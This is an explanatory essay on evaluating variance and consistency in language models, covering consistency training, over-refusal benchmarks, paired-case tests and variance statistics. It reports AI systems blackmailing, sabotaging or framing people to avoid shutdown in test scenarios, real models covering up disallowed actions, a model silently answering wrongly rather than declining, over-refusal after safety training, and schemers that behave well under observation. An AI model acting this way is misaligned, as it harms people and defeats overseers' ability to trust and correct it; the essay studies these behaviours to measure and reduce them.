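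The effect of model size was mixed. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Bias and variance both fell as these models got larger, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error.

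### Objections to the variance share

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critical blog post, objects that coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger in most of the experiments on model size. For example, error-incoherence fell with size in Gemma 3 models on four of five groups of questions. The post also argues that small models in the imitation experiment were biased because they lacked ability, not because they pursued a different goal, so the result is weak evidence about misaligned superintelligence. One of the paper's authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent.

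A more basic objection is that error-incoherence describes the composition of the error, not its size. In the table, the answers 4.9, 5, 5.1 have the highest possible error-incoherence and almost no error, while 3, 3, 3 have the lowest possible error-incoherence and a large error. The blog post illustrates this with a broken model that always gives the same answer, which would count as highly coherent.

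The problem is sharper when each outcome is simply safe or unsafe. If a safe outcome scores 1, an unsafe one scores 0 and the model acts unsafely with probability q, then

bias² = q², variance = q(1 − q), squared error = q

and the variance share is 1 − q. If a model leaks a user's data in half of its runs, the share is 50 per cent. An intervention that reduces the leaks to one run in a hundred raises the share to 99 per cent, although the model is now much safer. Reversing that change would lower the share and make the model more dangerous. The SWE-Bench measure has this property for each software test that a model's code should pass, so a comparison of shares there also depends on how often the models fail.

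The formula also can't show why a failure occurred. A model that leaked data by mistake in one of a hundred runs would have the same variance share as a model that leaked it deliberately at the same rate. The formula can't detect a schemer either, which is a model that behaves well under observation so that it can pursue its own aims later. If the schemer behaved well throughout the evaluation, there would be no errors to decompose.

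The measure still has some value as evidence, because a capable model with a fixed but wrong goal should tend to bring about the same bad outcome repeatedly. Widely scattered failures therefore count somewhat against that explanation. But papers should report the measure alongside the bias and variance themselves. Calculating it also requires a correct answer. Hägele and colleagues had none for open-ended questions about safety, so they reported only how much the answers' embeddings varied.

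### Changes that should not matter

An invariance test changes something that should not affect the answer and checks whether the answer stays the same. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, describes two kinds. In one, the evaluator rewords a question without changing its meaning. In the other, the evaluator keeps the question but changes irrelevant background details, such as the user's apparent race or gender.

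Average accuracy is a poor measure of invariance. Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings. It gets 55 right in both, 15 right only in the original wording, 15 only in the new wording, and 15 wrong in both. Its accuracy is 70 per cent in both wordings, but rewording changed whether it was right on 30 questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording typically changed overall accuracy by 0 to 5 per cent, yet models often failed reworded versions of questions they had answered correctly. They also often succeeded on rewordings of questions they had failed, so they could produce the answer but didn't do so dependably.

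An invariance test also needs a baseline for sampling variance, which is how often two answers to the same wording differ. If a model answers "yes" 90 per cent of the time under both wordings, rewording has no effect, but an answer to one wording will still differ from an answer to the other 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If training raised the rate of "yes" answers to 99 per cent under both wordings, the answers would differ only about 2 per cent of the time, and the model would appear less sensitive to wording even though only its sampling variance had changed.

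Recent models have done well on some invariance tests of moral judgement. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on ten pairs of equivalent moral scenarios, with and without extended reasoning. Each model gave the same verdict on both scenarios in at least nine of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error was about 20 percentage points.

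The same study varied the demographic details in ten other scenarios, with three versions of each. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten without extended reasoning and on one with it. GPT-5.5 was inconsistent on two without it and one with it. These counts don't show which group received the harsher verdicts.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) started with a larger set of 285 prompts that ask which of two problems to deal with first. A language model reworded them, and two judges checked whether the meaning had stayed the same. The 262 reworded prompts that passed went to four models, four times each. Rewording caused no statistically reliable change in how often the models put protecting a subject first. This suggests that the priority did not come from particular phrases, but it doesn't show whether the priority was right.

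A model whose output changes when a prompt is reworded may be responding reasonably to a change in meaning, so it is important to check that the rewordings are equivalent. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judge models agreed poorly with themselves when their instructions were reworded. Human annotators scored the rewordings 76 out of 100 for equivalence, which is high enough to suggest a real problem with the judges, but some of the disagreement may come from differences in meaning between the instructions.

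### Training for consistency

Consistency training tries to make a model ignore particular irrelevant details. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) applied it to both problems. Sycophancy here means choosing a wrong answer because the user suggested it. A jailbreak is text, such as a request to play an amoral character, that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse.

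In both problems, a wrapped prompt adds the suggestion or the jailbreak to a clean prompt. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the model first answers the clean prompt, and the developers then fine-tune it to give that same answer to the wrapped prompt. The model's own answers serve as the training data, so no one has to write ideal responses.

The second method, activation consistency training or ACT, works on the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. It minimises the average squared distance

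‖h(wrapped) − h(clean)‖²

where h(wrapped) is the trained model's activations on the wrapped prompt and h(clean) is the original model's activations on the clean one. The average covers every layer, but only the closing stretch of text that the two prompts share. Irpan and colleagues first checked that this could work by copying activations from clean prompts into a small Gemma model as it read wrapped ones. The share of questions on which it avoided the user's wrong suggestion rose from 49 to 86 per cent.

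The table shows the results of training against sycophancy. The middle columns give the percentage of questions on which a model avoided the wrong answer the user suggested, and the last columns give its accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

| Model | Avoided, before | Avoided, BCT | Avoided, ACT | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, BCT | Accuracy, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
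| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both methods raised the four Gemma models' scores by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points, mostly without reducing their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve. BCT raised its score by about 3 points, while ACT barely changed the score and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Direct preference optimisation, which Irpan and colleagues tried for comparison, made Gemini more sycophantic, reducing its score to 73.0 per cent.

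Consistency training teaches a model to repeat what it does on the clean prompt, including its mistakes. If the model answers a clean question wrongly, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains it to give the same wrong answer when a user makes a suggestion. This reduces the variation between prompts but doesn't correct the error. Irpan and colleagues warn that the same process could make a model consistently unsafe. In their jailbreak experiments, they avoided this by keeping only cases in which the model refused the clean request but complied when it was wrapped in a jailbreak.

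They also noticed that the trained models refused differently. After ACT, Gemini explained its refusals more, and it more often played along with a role while withholding the harmful information. They suggest that BCT may reduce the entropy of responses because it trains the model on specific tokens. If so, some of the fall in variance after BCT would reflect less variety in how the model refuses, not an improvement in safety.

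### Over-refusal

A model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak and have no variance in whether it complied. Researchers use over-refusal benchmarks to detect this failure. These benchmarks consist of harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. XSTest is one example. Another is the part of WildJailbreak that consists of harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks.

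Irpan and colleagues tested both harmful and harmless requests. After BCT, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 2.9 per cent of the jailbreaks in one harmful set, down from 67.8 per cent. But it also answered only 73.1 per cent of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 98.1 per cent. Yes-or-no outcomes vary most when they are evenly split, so the model's behaviour became more uniform on harmful requests and less uniform on harmless ones. Measuring variance on the jailbreaks alone would have missed the drop in harmless requests answered.

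The next table averages the results over two sets of harmful requests and, separately, over two sets of harmless ones. The gap between the two averages measures how well the model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. It would be zero for a model that refused everything or answered everything.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
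| Before training | 57.5% | 93.8% | 36.3 |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% | 50.2 |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% | 69.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 5.8% | 73.8% | 68.0 |
| Fine-tuning on an older model's responses | 12.6% | 85.1% | 72.5 |

BCT made the model refuse too much, but it also nearly doubled the gap, so a general tendency to refuse doesn't fully explain the improvement. Fine-tuning on responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash widened the gap about as much and preserved more of the answers to harmless requests, which weakens the case for using the model's own responses.

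The gap gives equal weight to both kinds of error, and a developer might reasonably choose other weights. The harmless sets contained only 191 prompts, chosen to be difficult, so they don't show how often the model would refuse ordinary users. The judge that identified refusals of harmless requests agreed with the researchers on 79 per cent of a deliberately difficult sample. Irpan and colleagues selected the training settings by a score that combined safety and helpfulness. Some other BCT settings refused fewer harmless requests but improved safety less. The researchers expect that adding harmless requests to the training data would reduce over-refusal.

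### Paired cases

Harmful and harmless benchmarks usually also differ in topic, length and style, so a model could separate them by a superficial cue. To control for this, evaluators use paired cases, two versions of a scenario that differ in only one decisive fact, and check whether the answer changes as it should.

For the honesty test, a user might ask a model to summarise a report. The model should summarise it in the version where it was able to open the file, and admit that it could not read it in the version where it received an error message. A model that always says it could not read the file would be right half the time if the evaluator scored the versions separately, but it would score zero if it had to get both right to earn a point. A model that chose between the two responses at random would get a quarter of the pairs right.

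Adding the decisive fact usually makes the prompt longer, so a model might be responding to the added length or to the mere mention of an error. Testing a version with an irrelevant addition, such as a message about an already resolved error in a different file, helps to rule this out. A robust model should give the same answer to this version as to the original, and a different answer only when the decisive fact changes.

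Whether a fact is relevant depends on the question. A user's age should not affect whether a model considers a lie acceptable, but it may affect the safe dose of a medicine. A model trained to ignore age everywhere would pass an invariance test on lying but give dangerous advice on doses. The evaluator therefore has to decide, before looking at the answers, which changes in the prompt should affect them.

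A model can also change its answer in response to a relevant fact, but in the wrong way. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a preliminary experiment with 129 two-option questions, each asked with and without a statement that the user intended harm. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly without the statement, but 48.1 per cent correctly with it.

The model had clearly responded to the stated intent, which is relevant. But it often gave a wrong answer instead of declining, and didn't say that it was withholding the right one. Goel and colleagues traced this to internal features that detect harm and trigger refusal, which together reduced the model's attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent.

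The 48.1 per cent is close to what guessing would produce, which fits the finding that the model attended less to the correct option. It could also come from a model that deliberately chose the wrong option on about half the questions. Repeated sampling would help distinguish the two, because guesses should vary between attempts while deliberate wrong answers should recur.

### Firmness and rigidity

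A model's answer varies less after a user objects if the model keeps a correct answer under pressure, which is firmness, but also if it keeps an incorrect answer despite good evidence, which is rigidity.

The sycophancy test that Irpan and colleagues used can't distinguish a model that resists only wrong suggestions from one that ignores users entirely, because the user's suggestion was always wrong. Both would do well, and so would a model that always rejected the suggestion, since the score counts how often the model avoids the suggested answer, not how often it is right.

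A fuller test would also include correct suggestions. Suppose that in 100 conversations the model's first answer is right and the user proposes a wrong one. In another 100, the first answer is wrong and the user proposes the correct one with a sound reason. The table shows how an intervention could make the model reject more of both the wrong and the correct suggestions.

| | Right answers kept | Good corrections accepted | Right at the end, of 200 | Answers changed, of 200 |
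|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 90 | 150 | 130 |
| After | 95 | 40 | 135 | 45 |

The model would score 95 per cent on a sycophancy test, up from 60, and would change its answers about a third as often. But it would end up with fewer correct answers because it would reject most valid corrections.

The overall effect depends on how often users are right. If wrong suggestions were three times as common as good corrections, the share of right final answers would rise from 67.5 to 81.3 per cent. A developer therefore needs both acceptance rates and an estimate of how often each situation occurs in use.

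The evidence the user gives also matters. "I think it's B" is weak evidence about the answer to a school mathematics problem, so a model has good reason to keep its answer, but a user who points out an arithmetic mistake gives it something to check. The most informative comparison uses correct and incorrect suggestions, each with and without an argument. A model that responded to the quality of the argument would accept a valid correction and reject an equally confident but faulty one, while a model that had learned only to resist users would reject both.

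Training a model only on wrong suggestions gives it no examples of suggestions it should accept. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their training might generalise into ignoring too much information. They checked for this by measuring accuracy on ordinary questions and whether the model still answered harmless requests, but neither check tests whether it still accepts a valid correction.

### How far training carries over

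A model may behave robustly in the situations a developer trained it on and poorly elsewhere. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Teaching Claude Why* by testing models as agents in fictional ethical dilemmas, where a model could advance its goal or avoid being shut down by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which were pretrained before these scenarios were published and so could not have recognised them from pretraining.

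Sonnet 4 was first trained on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, using only responses that avoided the unethical option. Average misconduct on three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Misconduct fell to about 3 per cent when the responses also discussed the model's ethics and values, and to about 1 per cent with almost three times as much of this data.

The researchers then trained the model on conversations that looked much less like the tests. In these, the user, rather than the model, faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave advice. This training achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million.

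| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misconduct on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models look nearly identical on the tests themselves, with almost no misconduct and therefore almost no variance in whether it occurred, but they differed in separate automated audits. Training on scenarios similar to the tests did not reduce misconduct in those audits, whereas the model trained to give advice did best on their overall measure of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it makes problems harder to detect without removing most of them.

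The same thing happened with a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic scenarios of this kind and almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on the synthetic scenarios.

The quality of the responses seems to explain much of the advice data's success. Claude drafted each response, then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why. Without that revision, misconduct was 19 per cent, close to the original 22 per cent. This supports the researchers' view that explaining why an action is right can work better than showing the action alone. But the datasets differed in several ways, so comparing advice with test-like scenarios can't isolate the effect of the explanations.

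In another experiment, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. This is a failure of invariance, because the name had no bearing on whether the action was ethical. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in fiction. They therefore trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. Training on both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, and the benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

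OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. Midtraining on documents about misaligned AIs worsened a model's behaviour in situations resembling the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour, it made little difference whether the documents had portrayed aligned or misaligned AIs. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But they do show that training on good examples of AI behaviour does not by itself ensure that the behaviour carries over.

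Unwanted behaviour also remains a concern at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Claude and other AI systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. One reason Lindsey gives for studying models' internal workings is to anticipate how training will shape their alignment.

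## Tests for interpreting a fall in variance

A fall in variance can be an improvement in one part of a model's behaviour and a problem in another, so a developer needs several pieces of evidence to interpret it. The eight tests below are a proposed way to collect them. Most draw on published methods, but nobody has tried the whole procedure. The early tests mostly reuse answers the developer already has, while the later ones need new prompts.

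| Test | Favours robustness | Favours collapse | Settles nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the variation the task should have | The task calls for agreement on whatever became uniform | The task calls for variety in whatever became uniform | The claim names no task or no source of variance |
| Find which component fell | Wording variance fell, and cases that should differ still do | Cases that should differ now get similar answers | Only the total is known, or only sampling variance fell |
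| Check the room left on the scale | More questions are always right | Questions that were sometimes right are now never right | Scores bunch at one end of the scale |
| Compare diversity among acceptable answers | Errors disappear and acceptable answers stay as varied | Acceptable answers become less varied on a task that needs variety | Too few answers are acceptable to compare |
| Check calibration | Confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones | Agreement or stated confidence rises and accuracy doesn't | Calibration error falls, but so does the AUROC |
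| Run paired cases | Only the decisive fact changes the answer | Both versions get the same answer | The versions differ in several ways at once |
| Test unfamiliar settings | Low error and low variance carry over | The gain disappears, or a stock answer turns up where it doesn't fit | The new cases resemble the training data |
| Ask for the alternatives | An ordinary request brings back sound alternatives | The model can't give them even when asked | Only the wording of the answers changes |

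### Claim, component and scale

Before looking at the results, the developer should write down a claim that they could show to be false. Almost no result could contradict "The model is more stable", so a better claim is "Rewording a question about a dose changes the answer less often, and the model still suggests several treatments", either half of which could be false. The claim also needs a standard of correctness, because consistent answers can be wrong. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models had the task of selecting genes that met a statistical threshold. They gave nearly the same list on every run, yet some lists shared no genes with the output of a standard statistical program.

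To identify which component of the variance fell, a test needs several wordings of each prompt and several answers to each wording. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, ran each altered prompt once, so they treat their estimate of wording variance as an upper limit that may include sampling variance. The kind of rewording also matters. Across their six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful paraphrases, which a language model had written, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 0.4 points on average, while the most harmful word-level changes, such as typing errors, lowered it by 6.5 points. A developer who tests only polished paraphrases may therefore overestimate how well a model handles real users' prompts. Format matters too. Pandey (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*, describes a service that made different decisions about the same access request depending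 on whether it arrived as ordinary text or as structured data.

A wording can help on some questions and hurt on others, and its average score can hide both effects. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) found that 54 per cent of the variability within questions, on average across four models, came from such wordings.

Sadrieh also points out that a question the model gets wrong in every wording has zero variance, so a model can look more stable by failing more consistently. Sadrieh therefore also reports variance over only the questions that the model answers correctly in at least one wording. For a before-and-after comparison, the developer should use one fixed list of questions that the model got right at least once in either condition. Otherwise, a question that went from sometimes right to never right would drop out of the second measurement, and the comparison would miss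 the decline.

### Acceptable answers and confidence

To separate removed errors from lost alternatives, reviewers should mark which answers are acceptable without knowing whether the model gave them before or after the intervention. The developer then compares equal numbers of acceptable answers per prompt, because a larger sample usually contains more distinct answers. If four of ten answers were acceptable before and nine of ten afterwards, the developer compares the original four with four chosen at random from the nine.

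Small samples show a model's usual answers but not its full range. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models. The poems relied heavily on a few stock words, opening phrases and rhymes, but the rarer ones were very diverse. A sample of ten poems per prompt would have shown the repetition but missed most of the diversity.

Calibration needs two figures from the same questions, the calibration error and the AUROC, because either can improve while the other gets worse.

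### Paired cases, unfamiliar settings and requests for alternatives

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) describes a case in which a uniform answer looked like understanding. LLaMA2-70B did well on stories about people who say something tactless because they don't know a relevant fact. But when researchers changed the stories to imply that the speaker did know, the model still attributed ignorance. That answer was always correct on the standard test, so only the altered stories revealed that the model gave it in both cases.

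The cases in unfamiliar settings should differ from the training data in topic and format. Sadrieh trained models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with different kinds of task. A method that penalised inconsistent answers made the models more consistent only on the training tasks. Another method, which dealt with conflicts between the training updates for different wordings, nearly halved the variance per question on the new tasks when all of a model's parameters were trained, with little loss of accuracy.

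The last test is whether an ordinary request, such as "What else could I try?", brings back sound alternatives, since few users will write an elaborate prompt. Rewording a question can be enough. Lin reports that GPT-4 failed the test about tactless remarks when researchers asked whether the speaker knew the fact that made the remark tactless, but passed when they asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 had avoided committing to either answer. If sound alternatives return this easily, only the model's default answers have narrowed, though users who don't know to ask will still miss the alternatives.

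### Statistics for a difference in variance

The developer should test every scenario in every wording, before and after the intervention, and collect several answers each time. With 100 scenarios, five wordings of each and four answers to each wording, there are 2,000 answers per condition. Answers to the same scenario tend to be similar, so these are not 2,000 independent observations. Lin warns that ignoring such grouping can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more.

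For independent, normally distributed scores, NIST's *Do two processes have the same standard deviation?* gives an interval for the ratio of two variances. With equal sample sizes it is

(s₁² / s₂²) / F to (s₁² / s₂²) × F

where s₁ and s₂ are the observed standard deviations and F is a critical value that depends on the sample size. With 30 scores in each condition, F is 2.10 for a 95 per cent interval. Its square root is 1.45, so the ratio of the standard deviations is uncertain by a factor of about 1.45 in each direction. The factor is about 2.0 with 10 scores and 1.22 with 100.

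If the standard deviation falls from 2 to 1 with 30 scores per condition, the ratio is 2 and the interval runs from 1.38 to 2.90, so the fall is clear. If it falls only to 1.5, the interval runs from 0.92 to 1.93, and the data are compatible with no change.

The interval is unreliable when scores are skewed or bunched, as ratings often are, because the underlying test is very sensitive to departures from normality (OpenStax, *Test of two variances*). Gastwirth, Gel and Miao (2009), in *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances on Statistical Theory*, describe Levene's test as robust to such departures. But Levene's test assumes independent scores, and the scores in a before-and-after comparison are paired because they come from the same scenarios.

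Resampling by case, a form of bootstrap, gives an interval for each variance component and for its change between conditions. The developer draws 100 scenarios at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each from both conditions. They recompute every component and its change, then repeat the process several thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results for each quantity form its interval. Resampling can't make up for having few scenarios, and it gives no information about models the developer didn't test.

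Using the same scenarios in both conditions also makes it easier to detect a change in the average score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compared many pairs of models on shared questions and found that the remaining noise usually came more from sampling answers than from the choice of questions. Collecting more answers per question would reduce this sampling noise.

### Interventions A and B with further evidence

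Interventions A and B both cut the total variance on the honesty test from 8 to 5, but A reduces error variance and B reduces true variance. The ratio of the standard deviation before the intervention to the one after is 1.26 in both cases. With 30 independent scores per condition, the confidence interval for this ratio would run from 0.87 to 1.83, which includes 1, so the developer couldn't even be sure that the total variance had fallen.

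Separating the components takes even more data. If the developer runs the test twice on 30 scenarios and the scores are roughly normal, the estimate of the original true variance is 4 ± 3.3. With 100 scenarios, the margin is about 1.8, small enough to detect B's fall from 4 to 1 most of the time.

Suppose the scores measure how much doubt the model expresses, which should be low for settled facts and high for open questions. The results in the last four rows of the table are invented.

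| | Before | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True variance | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Error variance | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Both versions right, of 100 pairs (invented) | 58 | 81 | 34 |
| Calibration error (invented) | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| AUROC (invented) | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Effective number of answers among five acceptable ones (invented) | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 |

These results favour robustness for A. The model responds to decisive facts more often, its confidence is more accurate, and its acceptable answers are almost as varied as before. Chance is unlikely to explain the change in the paired cases. If 28 pairs went from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times with an intervention that had no effect. The developer still has to test the model in unfamiliar settings before making a broader claim.

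B looks like collapse. The model expresses similar doubt about settled and open questions, and its confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones.

The further evidence could also have reversed the conclusion about A. If the model had got only 30 pairs right after A, the same variance components would have meant that it was repeating its mistakes more consistently.

How we should judge B depends partly on the claim being tested. If the scores measured whether the model avoids lying, the fall in true variance would count in B's favour as long as the average score was high.

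### A mixed verdict

An intervention can make one behaviour more robust while another collapses. In a hypothetical example, safety training cuts a medical assistant's answer rate from 20 to 2 per cent for harmful requests, but only from 95 to 94 per cent for harmless requests that look similar. Its advice on chronic pain still gives correct doses, but the effective number of treatments it suggests falls from 4.0 to 1.5.

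The developer should report both results, because an average would hide the loss. If the assistant can give sound advice on the missing treatments when users ask for other options, a new system prompt telling it to mention several may be enough. If it can't, the developer probably needs to change the training data, and should repeat the refusal tests afterwards.

### An audit of a study that equates low variance with stability

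Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, treat lower variance as a sign of greater stability. They had a language model rewrite each of 12,000 instructions in ten ways, for example by adding typing errors, irrelevant background or vague phrases. Qwen-plus answered all 132,000 originals and rewrites, and Grok-4-fast scored the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher average scores had smaller standard deviations across their 11 versions, a relationship the paper calls a scaling law. The standard deviation explained 70 per cent of the variation in the averages.

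Arithmetic alone could produce much of that relationship. If ten answers score 85 and one scores 30, the bad answer lowers the average from 85 to 80 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 15.8. Occasional failures therefore move the average and the standard deviation in opposite directions, whatever causes the failures.

Xie and colleagues then built an agent that rewrites prompts by adding technical terms and explicit instructions. They compared original and rewritten prompts on 2,000 samples for each of six tasks. The table shows the judge's scores.

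| Task | Mean, original | Mean, rewritten | SD, original | SD, rewritten | Fall in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 40% |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 23% |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 | 29% |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 | 33% |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 | 50% |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 | 53% |

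The falls in variance are probably real. Xie and colleagues give no confidence intervals, but with 2,000 independent scores the ratio of standard deviations would be uncertain by only about 5 per cent. Even if the scores came from about 180 instructions with 11 versions each, the smallest fall would be unlikely to be due to chance.

The limits of the scoring scale alone do not explain the study's results. For code, the higher mean lowers the largest possible standard deviation by 11 per cent, much less than the observed fall of 40 per cent. For creative writing, the mean moved towards the middle of the scale, which left more room for variation. The judge's instructions are a greater concern. In the main experiment, the judge scored all 11 answers to an instruction together and had to give different scores to answers that differed only slightly, which can create a spread in scores even when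 the answers are nearly equal in quality.

The study does not establish which component fell. Its description of the six-task comparison does not make clear whether the standard deviations measure variation between wordings of one instruction or between different instructions. The rewordings in the main experiment are also not all equivalent. Adding "roughly" or "if applicable" can change what a user is asking for, so a good model might answer differently.

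The study also fails the test of stating how much variation each task should have, because it counts a lower standard deviation as an improvement for both poems and sums. In Xie and colleagues' own example, the agent changes a request for a Python function that sorts a list into one that specifies the QuickSort algorithm. Answers to the original prompt ranged from Python's built-in sorting to the inefficient bubble sort. Some of the stability therefore comes from narrowing the request, which rules out bubble sort but also the built-in method, usually the sensible choice.

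Standard deviation fell most in the two tasks where the average score also fell. Xie and colleagues accept the lower averages in exchange for a higher minimum quality, but the figures are mixed on whether that minimum rose. In creative writing, the score two standard deviations below the mean rose from 60.6 to 64.0, but the score one standard deviation below fell from 69.7 to 68.3. The score two standard deviations above the mean fell from 97.1 to 81.1. If the scores are roughly normal, the best writing's scores fell far more than the worst writing's scores rose. The argument is stronger for health, where the scores at both points below the mean rose. But they describe the new health answers as resistant to hallucination without reporting a separate count of false statements.

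Four tests have not yet been run: diversity among acceptable answers, calibration, paired cases and requests for alternatives. The study only partly covers unfamiliar settings, because its six tasks share one answer-writing model, one judge and one collection of English prompts. For code, mathematics, format conversion and logic puzzles, higher averages and lower variance are consistent with fewer errors. The evidence suggests mode collapse in creative writing and is mixed for health. The most useful next step would be to mark the acceptable answers in a sample from each task.

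### Comparison with two published frameworks

Lin's workflow has six stages: define the research goal, validate the measuring instrument, design the experiment, run and document it, analyse the data, and keep the conclusions within the evidence. Like the tests proposed here, it starts with the claim and distinguishes repeated runs from rewordings. Lin warns that unusually high consistency between questionnaire items may mean that the model is generating a coherent narrative instead of answering each item independently.

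Lin's workflow is more thorough than the eight tests in checking whether a score measures what it should and in registering the analysis in advance. A developer who wants to claim that a model is honest should complete the workflow's validation stage before applying the eight tests. But the workflow is designed for psychological research and has no specific test for whether a model has lost alternative outputs.

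Lin argues that an unreliable instrument can't be valid, and so requires reliability to be established first. This is sound advice for ranking scenarios or models, but a low reliability coefficient isn't enough reason to stop investigating. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) had models repeatedly sort statements about values. Two Qwen3 models gave the same ordering every time, while GPT-5.1's orderings correlated at only 0.47 at temperature 0. The paper found that highly stable answers could fail to reproduce the structure of human values, and that moderately stable ones could partly reproduce it.

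*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) uses the term for cases where a system is failing but every measurement in use looks normal. The blindness is structural if no available signal could reveal the failure, and incidental if a suitable measurement exists but nobody has set it up. Mode collapse is one of Bajaj's examples. The reward rises during training and each answer looks good by itself, so the problem is visible only when answers are compared. By Bajaj's definitions, this blindness is usually incidental, because the developer already has the answers to compare.

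Bajaj also cites simulated data from Pandey as empirical evidence. In the simulation, diversity fell 6.5-fold while accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 because Pandey designed it to stay steady. This shows that diversity can collapse without accuracy falling, but not how often this happens. Pandey also describes a real recommendation system whose content was repetitive for one to two weeks before anyone confirmed it, but gives no detailed figures.

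The simulation also shows that the choice of measure can hide a collapse. The number of categories fell from 20 to 3, but Pandey's entropy score fell only from 0.965 to 0.867, because the score divides entropy by the maximum possible for the remaining categories. The effective number of categories, calculated from the undivided entropy, fell from about 18 to 2.6.

### Cost and disputed norms

A developer testing a routine prompt change can stop as soon as one of the eight tests refutes the claim, and a small pilot shows where more data would help. In simulations for *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, a pilot identified the most useful design change every time under the default assumptions. On MMLU, the pilot led to sampling more questions first, then adding new wordings once the questions ran out. At larger budgets, this roughly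 halved the error compared with using a single wording. Human review of acceptable answers will often cost more than generating them, so developers could reserve it for tasks where variety matters.

The amount of testing should also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Bajaj proposes failure budgets that allow one failure per 1,000 requests in uses such as medical triage and 100 per 1,000 in experiments, with severe failures counting more. (In one worked example, Bajaj reports that five weighted failures in 100,000 requests use 50 per cent of the strictest budget, but the correct figure is 5 per cent.) A strict budget requires a large test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that failures occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 independent cases without a failure. Lin defends slower research by arguing that fragile findings do more damage in the long run.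 That argument is stronger for a medical assistant than for a tool that suggests pet names.

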